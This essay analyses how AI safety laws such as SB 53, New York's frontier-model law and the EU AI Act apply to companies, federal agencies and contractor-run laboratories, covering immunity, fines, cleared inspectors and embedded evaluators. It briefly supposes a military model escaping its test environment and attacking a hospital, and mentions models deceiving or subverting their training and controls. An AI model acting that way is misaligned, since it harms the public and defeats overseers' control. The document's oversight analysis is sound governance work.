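Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that is capable of helping someone hack into a power station. The developer finishes training in February 2027, uses the model in-house until June, then offers it to scientists in California, New York and Europe.

The model is equally dangerous whoever owns it, but the owner's duties vary a great deal.

| Owner | Impact assessment | Transparency | Incident reporting | If offered in Europe |
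|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | Yes, in both states | Yes, in both states | Yes, in both states | All three duties |
| The same company under a federal contract | Yes, but the contract may override California's law | Yes, with the same exception | Yes, with the same exception | All three, unless the model is only for military or security use |
| Contractor-run laboratory | Unclear | Unclear | Security breaches; unclear for other AI incidents | Probably all three |
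| Civilian federal agency | Only for high-impact uses | A list of uses, but no report on the model | Security breaches only | Probably all three, but hard to enforce |
| Military or intelligence agency | Internal policy only | Nothing for the public | Security breaches; some reports to Congress | None, if the model is only for military or security use |

Both states treat the company as a developer as soon as it begins training, so it must publish a safety plan before anyone outside the company can use the model. From February to June it must send the states summaries of its in-house risks. In June it must publish a transparency report.

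A federal contract might override California's law on a few points, but in New York the company would have to rely on its right to redact information for national security. The contract would not affect the company's duties in Europe unless the customer wanted the model only for defence or security.

If a civilian agency such as NASA trained the model with its own staff, New York's law would exclude the agency and the Constitution would probably protect it from California's. The White House memo M-25-21 would not require an assessment of the model during basic research, but it would if the agency later used the model for something high-impact, such as controlling critical infrastructure. Helping scientists write code might not qualify as high-impact, even though the same model could help a criminal attack a power station.

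In June, NASA would have to decide for itself whether the model was too dangerous to release, because the memo favours publishing AI code and weights.

### Military and intelligence agencies

A model that the NSA trained for spying would fall outside M-25-21 and come under separate policies. The Biden administration issued the most detailed one in October 2024. That policy prohibited some uses, such as removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. For high-impact uses, it required agencies to assess the risks, test the system, train its operators and keep an inventory. An agency's chief AI officer could waive many of these requirements.

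President Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026 puts more emphasis on fast access to the best models. Both policies are mainly about adopting and using AI. Neither gives an external regulator the power to stop the NSA from training a model or to inspect the model's weights. The president can also change such a policy at any time and classify parts of it.

By law, intelligence agencies must keep Congress's two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, including significant failures. If the NSA's model escaped its test environment and attacked a hospital, that would probably count as a significant failure. A separate law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 48 hours about certain sensitive cyber operations. But that law concerns operations the military meant to carry out, so it might not cover an attack that nobody ordered.

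These reports could reach powerful people quickly, which is an advantage over California's yearly totals. But the committees have small staffs and much else to oversee, and they have no duty to warn the hospital or other AI developers.

### The contractor-run laboratory

The hardest case is a laboratory that the Department of Energy owns and a contractor runs. M-25-21's definition of an agency excludes most of these laboratories, although the department has applied the memo to tools at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. Whether SB 53 applies depends first on who the contractor is. The department's four laboratory sites in California each have a different kind of operator.

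| Site | Operator | Is the operator a "person" under SB 53? | Revenue above $500 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLAC | Stanford University | Yes | Yes |
| Sandia's Californian site | A Honeywell subsidiary | Yes | Yes, with its parent |
| Lawrence Livermore | A company whose partners include Bechtel and the University of California | Yes | Depends on what counts as revenue |
| Lawrence Berkeley | University of California | Unclear | Yes |

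If all four trained the same model, Stanford and Honeywell's subsidiary would look like large frontier developers, while the University of California could argue that a public university isn't a "person". Yet the federal government owns the work at all four sites and pays for nearly all of it. The differences come from contracts the department awarded for reasons unrelated to AI.

The revenue test fits Livermore badly. The laboratory's operator spends about $3 billion of federal money a year but keeps only a fee in the tens of millions. If "gross revenues" include the money that passes through the contract, the operator is a large developer. If they include only the fee, it is a smaller developer unless it has a high-revenue affiliate. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines an affiliate by control, and perhaps none of Livermore's partners controls the operator alone. The operator would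 then have only a smaller developer's duties, which SB 53 doesn't back with fines.

The operator might next invoke SB 53's exception for conflicts with federal contracts. The department's standard laboratory contract requires the contractor to comply with applicable state laws, so it doesn't obviously conflict with SB 53. But if department officials wanted to keep an incident quiet, they could create a conflict by amending the contract to forbid the operator to send information about the model to California.

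Nuclear secrecy could create a more genuine conflict. Livermore designs nuclear weapons, and the Atomic Energy Act treats information about their design as secret from the moment it exists. One of the Genesis Mission's challenges involves digitising eight decades of nuclear research. If the laboratory trained its model on weapons data, the weights might be classified, and the operator couldn't lawfully describe some of the model's abilities to a state official who lacked clearance. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

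### United States v. Washington

Even if SB 53 covered the operator and the contract allowed the operator to comply, the Constitution might bar California from enforcing the law. The most recent Supreme Court case on the subject, *United States v. Washington* (2022), concerned Hanford, a former plutonium plant in Washington State. The federal government hires contractors to clean up the site, and their workers risk exposure to radioactive and toxic waste.

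In 2018 the state made it easier for federal contractors' employees at Hanford to claim compensation. If one of them developed any of a long list of illnesses, including many cancers, the law presumed that the job had caused it. Other workers in the state generally had to prove the cause. The federal government would bear much of the extra cost because it reimburses its contractors.

The Supreme Court unanimously struck the law down. A state may not discriminate against the federal government or its contractors unless Congress clearly allows it. Washington State relied on a federal statute that lets states apply their workers' compensation laws on federal land. The Court held that this statute let the state treat Hanford like other workplaces but did not let it impose special costs there.

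SB 53 passes this test more easily because it doesn't single out federal contractors. But if people became worried about Livermore's model, the decision would stop California from passing a special law for that laboratory. Any state rule for a federal laboratory's contractor must cover ordinary companies too.

New York's law is more vulnerable because it exempts Empire AI, the state's own research consortium, but not the company that runs Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, for the Department of Energy. In *Phillips Chemical Co. v. Dumas Independent School District* (1960), the Supreme Court struck down a Texas tax that treated companies leasing federal land worse than those leasing state land. Brookhaven's operator could make a similar argument, although New York might reply that Empire AI does different work.

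The Constitution also restricts direct state regulation of federal work, even by a law that treats everyone alike. In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), which involved a uranium plant in Ohio, the Supreme Court said that this protection covers a federally owned facility even when a private contractor runs it. Congress can remove the protection but must do so clearly.

It is often hard to say what counts as direct regulation. Three earlier cases suggest how courts might treat an AI law:

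- In *Leslie Miller, Inc. v. Arkansas* (1956), the Supreme Court held that Arkansas couldn't require a state licence from a contractor building on a US air base.
- In *Boeing Co. v. Movassaghi* (2014), a federal appeals court struck down a Californian law on cleaning up a former nuclear research site, partly because it dictated how the Energy Department's contractor should do the work.
- In *Nwauzor v. GEO Group* (2025), the same appeals court let Washington State apply its minimum wage to detainees who worked for a private company running a federal immigration detention centre.

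SB 53's incident-reporting duty probably has the best chance of surviving, because it would inform California of incidents without controlling how Livermore trains a model. The duty to follow a safety plan is closer to what the court rejected in *Boeing*, although the operator would write the plan itself. New York's filing rule looks weakest because it resembles the licence in *Leslie Miller*. Under the text published by the New York State Legislature, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed an ownership statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs.

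A company that trained a model for the government in its own data centre would have a weaker claim to protection than Livermore's operator, because the facility wouldn't be federal property. Even if the two did identical work for the same department, a court might let California regulate only the company, although ownership of the building is a poor guide to how much oversight a model needs.

### If the laboratory released the model in Europe

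The EU AI Act's definition of a provider includes a "public authority, agency or other body", and the Act applies to providers outside the EU that offer their models there. A federal laboratory could therefore be a provider, whether or not a court regarded its contractor as part of the government. The Act exempts some foreign public authorities, but only when they use AI under agreements on law enforcement or judicial cooperation.

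The EU also uses a lower threshold. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the laboratory's model would have used 20 times that many. The provider would have to notify the Commission, test the model for serious risks, reduce them, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Releasing the weights for free wouldn't remove these duties.

A laboratory's best defence would be the exclusion for models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A model that only predicts the behaviour of fusion plasma might qualify. But the model in this example can also write ordinary software and plan a cyberattack. If the laboratory let anyone download it, companies could use it for their own products, and the laboratory would find it hard to argue that research was the model's sole purpose.

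The provider of a Genesis Mission model could also be hard to identify, since it need not be the body that trained the model. Arcee AI expects to release Genesis-Science-1 itself, but the Department of Energy (2026) describes releasing open-weight models as its own initiative. If the download page carried the department's name, the department might be the provider in Europe even though Arcee would be the developer in California.

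Enforcing the Act against a US laboratory would be difficult. The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A federal agency has no ordinary turnover and would probably claim immunity from the fine. The Commission could instead order the provider to withdraw the model from the European market, but it couldn't retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

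### What Apertus's makers published

Apertus, a model built by Swiss universities, shows how a public developer deals with the EU rules in practice. Its makers released the first version in September 2025, a month after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began. Switzerland isn't in the EU, but anyone in the EU can download the model.

Training the larger version took a little under two-thirds of the computing power at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so its makers didn't have to test it for catastrophic risks or report serious incidents under the rules for the most capable models. Releasing it under an open licence also exempted them from some of the ordinary paperwork. They still had to publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with European copyright law.

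The developers published the summary and a document explaining how they follow the EU's voluntary code of practice. They also released the weights, the training code, intermediate versions of the model and the means to reconstruct the training data. When website owners had asked AI crawlers to stay away, the developers removed those sites' pages from older collections as well. People can write to one address about copyright and another about personal data. The developers planned a filter, which users would download regularly, to remove personal information from the model's answers after someone asked for its deletion.

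This is more openness than the Act requires or the leading companies offer. But transparency suited Apertus's developers, who wanted to build an open model and whose researchers benefit from publishing their methods. Their record doesn't show that a weapons laboratory would be as open, or that a public developer would report an embarrassing incident.

A larger successor would be a better test. If the Swiss universities trained it with about 60% more computing power, they would cross the EU's threshold and have the same duties as OpenAI to assess serious risks and report incidents. If the assessments revealed something dangerous, they would also have to decide whether to keep releasing the weights. A US laboratory that released an equally powerful model in Europe would have to give the Commission the same information, but it might have to ask the Department of Energy which test results were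 classified.

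## Could one set of duties cover both sectors?

One law could impose the same basic duties on every developer of a dangerous model and add others for particular uses. It would be fairly easy to write but much harder to enforce against a government, because a government may be immune from fines, may classify the evidence and may be able to dismiss the regulator.

### Four designs

Legislators could write separate rules for each sector, as the United States mostly does now. They could also write identical rules for both and appoint either a single enforcer or separate ones. The EU's approach is close to identical rules with separate enforcers, since the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) polices AI in the EU's own institutions. Or legislators could set minimum duties for anyone whose model has a certain capability, then add further duties for states that use AI to coerce people and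 for companies that sell it.

| Design | Gaps left | Cost | Secrecy | Independence of the enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | Large, and contractor-run laboratories may fit neither set | Low at first, since many of the rules exist | Easy, because each agency guards its own secrets | Weak for governments, which mostly police themselves |
| Identical rules, one enforcer | Small for model safety, larger for people's rights | One team of experts, all with security clearance | Hard, because one office holds both trade secrets and military secrets | Good, if the government can't overrule it |
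| Identical duties, separate enforcers | Small at first, but may grow if the enforcers interpret the duties differently | Two teams of experts | Easier, because only one team needs clearance | Good for companies, uncertain for governments |
| Common floor with additions | Smallest, though people will dispute which additions apply | One or two teams, plus specialists in rights and consumer protection | Depends on whether secret models get cleared inspectors | Depends on who enforces the floor |

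Rules that suited both sectors would leave out much of what each one needs. New York requires large developers to disclose their owners, which would be pointless for a ministry. A right to appeal against a refused benefit is irrelevant to someone using a chatbot to plan a holiday.

Separate enforcers would compete for the few people who can test a frontier model. They could also come to interpret the same duty differently. For example, SB 53 requires a report when a model's deception shows a "materially higher" catastrophic risk, and an office that answered to the government would be under pressure to read that phrase narrowly. A shared technical office that wrote the tests for both enforcers would help. Ball would let several private bodies compete to do the checking, with safeguards against a race to the bottom, since a laboratory that could choose its own checker might choose the most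 lenient.

Under a shared set of minimum duties, everyone who trained a general-purpose model with more than a set number of operations would have to test it for dangerous capabilities, protect its weights, report incidents and let outsiders check the results. Smaller models would also be covered if tests showed the same capabilities. A police force that used the model would also have to assess its effects on people's rights and offer them an appeal. A company that sold it would have to tell customers and investors the truth about its risks and be able to pay for harm. These extra duties should depend on what an organization does with the model, so a national laboratory that sold access to its model would take on the commercial duties too.

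### Why work moves to the side with lighter duties

The main reason to set the same minimum duties for both sectors is that an organisation can often get the same work done in the other sector. If only public developers had to assess a model before training it, an agency in a hurry could buy a model from a company. If only companies had to, a company could do the work under a government contract.

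Both kinds of move have happened outside AI. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get someone's location history from a phone company. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator that it bought phone location data from commercial brokers and didn't think the ruling required it to get a warrant to do so. In the other direction, reactor companies got a faster safety review by building under contract with the Energy Department.

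There is no known comparable case of anyone moving a frontier AI project to avoid a safety duty, so the AI examples here are predictions.

| Move | Duty avoided | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency buys phone location data | Getting a warrant | Documented |
| Reactor company builds under an Energy Department contract | NRC review of the test reactor | Documented |
| Company trains a model under a federal contract | Any part of SB 53 that strictly conflicts with the contract | Prediction |
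| Company gets Empire AI to train a model for it | New York's duties on frontier developers | Prediction |
| Agency buys a model instead of building one | Any assessment that applied only to public developers | Prediction |

Canada's directive and the US memo on high-impact AI already apply to software that agencies buy, so an agency can't avoid them by buying software instead of building it. Buying would become attractive if a legislature put heavy duties on government laboratories and none on their suppliers, but no such law exists yet.

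Developers probably wouldn't move work to the other sector mainly to save money, since an assessment costs little compared with the roughly $185 million it might take to rent computers for 10^26 training operations. They are more likely to move for speed or secrecy. Moving also brings constraints. A company under contract has to satisfy its customer, and an agency that buys a model may have to accept the supplier's limits, as the Pentagon found with Anthropic. These constraints will keep some work where it is, but the projects most likely to move anyway are those that somebody badly wants to hurry or hide, which regulators have the most reason to examine.

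Buyers could help close the gap. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes a national register on which developers would confidentially tell the government how they had trained and tested a frontier model and what risks they knew of. Commercial buyers would face penalties if they didn't check that a model was registered, so suspending a registration could quickly halt its use. If government buyers had to check too, an agency couldn't avoid the duty by buying an unregistered model. But the register would cover models that developers want to deploy in the country, and a laboratory that kept a model for its own use would have no buyer to check its registration.

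### Fining a government

Ohio spent six years trying to make the Energy Department clean up a uranium plant at Fernald and pay penalties. In *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly given up the federal government's immunity from fines for past violations.

Less than six months later, the U.S. Congress passed the *Federal Facility Compliance Act of 1992*. It waived that immunity under hazardous waste law and added federal agencies to the law's definition of a "person", the word that SB 53 leaves undefined. EPA must act against an agency in the same circumstances as against anyone else, although the agency can meet EPA's head before an order becomes final. States can inspect federal sites and fine them. Individual officials don't have to pay civil fines for what they do at work, but they can face criminal penalties.

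The Energy Department got a special three-year exemption from fines for storing waste that was both radioactive and hazardous, some of which nobody yet knew how to treat. After that, it stayed exempt only if it followed a treatment plan that the state or EPA had approved. An AI law could likewise give a laboratory time when a safeguard doesn't exist yet, in return for a plan that an outside body approves and can enforce.

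Compliance improved after the Act. In 1993, 44% of inspected federal facilities were free of the most serious hazardous waste violations, according to FedCenter's *Feds Still Improving*. The figure rose to 88% by 1998 and later reached about 90%. Fines may not explain all of the improvement, because FedCenter is a government service that helps agencies comply, and its data start after the Act passed and include no private sites for comparison. Still, such a large improvement in five years suggests that penalties can work on governments.

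Congress's waiver of federal agencies' immunity from fines for past violations covers only hazardous waste. The 1992 ruling also protected agencies from such fines under the Clean Water Act, and Congress did not change that part of the ruling. An AI law would need its own explicit waiver for agencies to be fined in the same way.

The EU AI Act allows fines on the EU's own institutions but sets them much lower than fines on companies.

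| Breach | Maximum for a company | Maximum for an EU institution |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use of AI | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €1.5 million |
| Most other breaches | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €750,000 |

Under Article 100 of the AI Act, when the European Data Protection Supervisor fines an EU institution, it must consider the institution's budget and whether the institution reported the breach itself. The fine must not affect the institution's effective operation, so it is unlikely to deter breaches, though the embarrassment might. The article refers to AI systems, so it is unclear how it would apply to an EU agency that had only trained a model. Each member state decides how far to fine its own public authorities.

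### When one agency fines another

Fines between government agencies raise a separation-of-powers problem. The US president supervises the executive branch and settles disputes between its agencies. Courts generally won't hear one agency's lawsuit against another, because they treat both as the same party.

In *Administrative Assessment of Civil Penalties Against Federal Agencies* (1997), the Justice Department's lawyers agreed with EPA that it could fine federal agencies up to $25,000 a day for breaking the Clean Air Act, despite the Defense Department's objection. They reasoned that Congress had clearly included agencies and that nothing in the Act stopped the president from reviewing a fine. In 1994 they had rejected a similar power for the housing department because the statute wasn't explicit enough. Military bodies get no automatic exemption under this reasoning. The Department of Justice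 (1989) had applied it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fines on the Air Force, and concluded that the two should settle any dispute within the executive branch. EPA takes its own cases against federal facilities to administrative bodies instead of courts, according to its *Federal Facilities Civil Enforcement*.

An AI law could therefore let one federal agency fine another if it said so plainly. But the fine would be constitutional only if the president could cancel it, which makes it weak when the president wants a model finished quickly. The 1992 Act partly solves this by letting states impose fines, since governors don't answer to the president. Laboratory contractors are easier to penalise than agencies, because they aren't part of the executive branch and a federal regulator could take them to court. Government-owned companies are harder to penalise. An appeals court held that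 an EPA order against the Tennessee Valley Authority had no legal effect. The Department of Justice asked the Supreme Court to review that decision and consider whether the two bodies could litigate against each other, but the Court declined to hear the case.

Another objection is that fines on public bodies move public money in a circle. The agency pays the Treasury, which funds the agency, so taxpayers neither gain nor lose. But a fine still affects the official who has to explain the missing money to Congress, and Earnhart and Jacobson found that public sites committed fewer violations after enforcement. Some of the money also doesn't return to the Treasury, because the 1992 Act generally requires states to spend fines from federal agencies on protecting the environment. An AI law could send fines to victims or to independent testing.

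The size of the fine is a more serious problem. SB 53's maximum of $1 million is about 0.02% of Los Alamos's annual budget. An order to stop training would matter far more to the lab.

### Inspectors with security clearances

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is good evidence that outside enforcement can work for classified models, which some people dispute. The board keeps cleared inspectors at several of the Energy Department's defence sites, including Los Alamos, and publishes their short weekly reports. In 2018, though, the department issued an order that limited what the board could see, and Congress changed the law the following year to protect its access.

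Five inspectors would add only slightly to the risk of a leak, because a frontier project would already employ many people with security clearances. The inspectors also wouldn't need to know everything. They could check whether a model's weights are secure without knowing which foreign network the model will attack.

Inspectors general could start sooner, because they can already demand an agency's documents and have staff with security clearances. But few of those staff know how to test a frontier model. The defence secretary can also block some of the Pentagon inspector general's investigations on national security grounds, although the inspector general must then tell Congress. An inspector general's office might do better to host outside evaluators who have the technical expertise, and provide them with clearances and legal access.

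### Notice to a legislative committee

A government could also be required to notify a few legislators in secret. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, propose this duty for AI systems that can start offensive cyber operations without a person approving each one. If an operation could affect civilian infrastructure, the government would have to notify a cleared committee within 72 hours of authorising the system. The notice would confirm that officials had reviewed who was responsible and whether the operation was proportionate, and would describe the targets and foreseeable collateral effects. The committee could then question the reviewers in private. Malik and colleagues reason that officials can easily write a false summary but would struggle to keep a false story consistent under questioning. They admit that nobody seems to have tested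 this directly.

Malik and colleagues examined oversight bodies in six countries and found that at most one, the US intelligence committees, could lawfully receive such a notice today, and only for intelligence operations. Britain's committee can't normally examine an operation that is still under way, and Australia's can't review particular operations at all. Malik and colleagues prefer Canada's rule, which lets a minister delay the review of a continuing operation but requires the minister to give reasons and ends the delay when the operation ends. The US position is somewhat better than they suggest, because they leave out the law that requires the Pentagon to report certain sensitive cyber operations within 48 hours.

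They also admit a serious weakness. The duty begins only when the government itself determines that a system meets the test, so a government that never makes that determination never has to notify anyone. They propose attaching the duty to the authorisation instead. That would help, but officials would still decide whether the system they had authorised was an offensive one.

The proposal covers the use of cyberweapons, but a legislature could adapt it to cover the training of models. The law could require a laboratory to notify the committee within 72 hours of starting a training run planned to exceed 10^26 operations. Officials would have less room to dispute a numerical threshold, and the computer's records would show whether the run had passed it. The committee still couldn't stop the run unless the law gave it that power.

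### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies began letting outsiders work inside them in late 2026. A few months earlier, evaluators had much less freedom. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it was under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its results (METR, 2026).

In October, Anthropic gave a METR team "employee-like access", according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six staff have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It can require redactions in a few categories, such as customer data and model designs, but METR can tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

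OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four partners: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models subvert their own training or controls, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, but Apollo can explain publicly what limits it worked under.

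Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the pilot fell far short of that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees but is glad the pilot is happening, since nobody forced OpenAI to run it.

Even limited access of this kind can reveal things that testing the finished model can't. Apollo argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose long before final testing, which could not have caught it.

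The companies can still end these arrangements. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges wrote before Anthropic published its terms, and METR's critical review in October suggests that social ties haven't silenced it. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares METR to the examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

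### What a national laboratory would have to allow

A national laboratory could invite evaluators, but the department that owned it could end the visit as easily as a company could. A statute should give evaluators the right to enter the laboratory, and Congress should pay them. The contract to run the laboratory would also have to require the contractor to cooperate, because it employs the staff the evaluators need to question.

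The evaluators would need security clearances. Checks can take months, and foreign citizens generally can't get a full clearance, which would rule out some good candidates. At an Energy Department laboratory, the department would also decide who could inspect its own work. A deadline for clearance decisions and a right to an outside appeal would make it harder for the department to keep critics out.

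Publication would be the hardest part. Anthropic agreed in advance which kinds of information it could remove, but officials could classify a finding after the evaluators had made it, and anyone who published it could go to prison. The evaluators would need the right to send the full report to cleared legislators and to publish an unclassified summary. Someone outside the laboratory's department would need to settle disputes over what the summary could include. At a minimum, the evaluators should be free to say that officials had removed something and whether they agreed with the removal.

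### The cost to public research

Common duties could burden scientists who have little money and whose models pose little danger. A university that had to write a safety plan for every model might stop building them. A high threshold would avoid most of this burden, since a model like Apertus would fall well below it. Minimum duties that applied only to general-purpose models would also exempt specialised scientific software.

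Above the threshold, testing and reporting would add only a modest cost. If ten people did this work at $300,000 each, they would cost $3 million a year, less than 2% of the $185 million for renting computers. Delay could cost more, because an expensive machine might stand idle while an inspector waited for a security clearance, so inspectors should have their clearances before the model's training begins.

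The conflict with open science is harder to avoid. Many public researchers want to release their models' weights, as the developers of Apertus did, so that others can study and improve them. A common set of minimum duties might forbid this for a model with a dangerous capability. That would make it harder for other scientists to study and improve the model, though a university could still let them study it on the university's computers.
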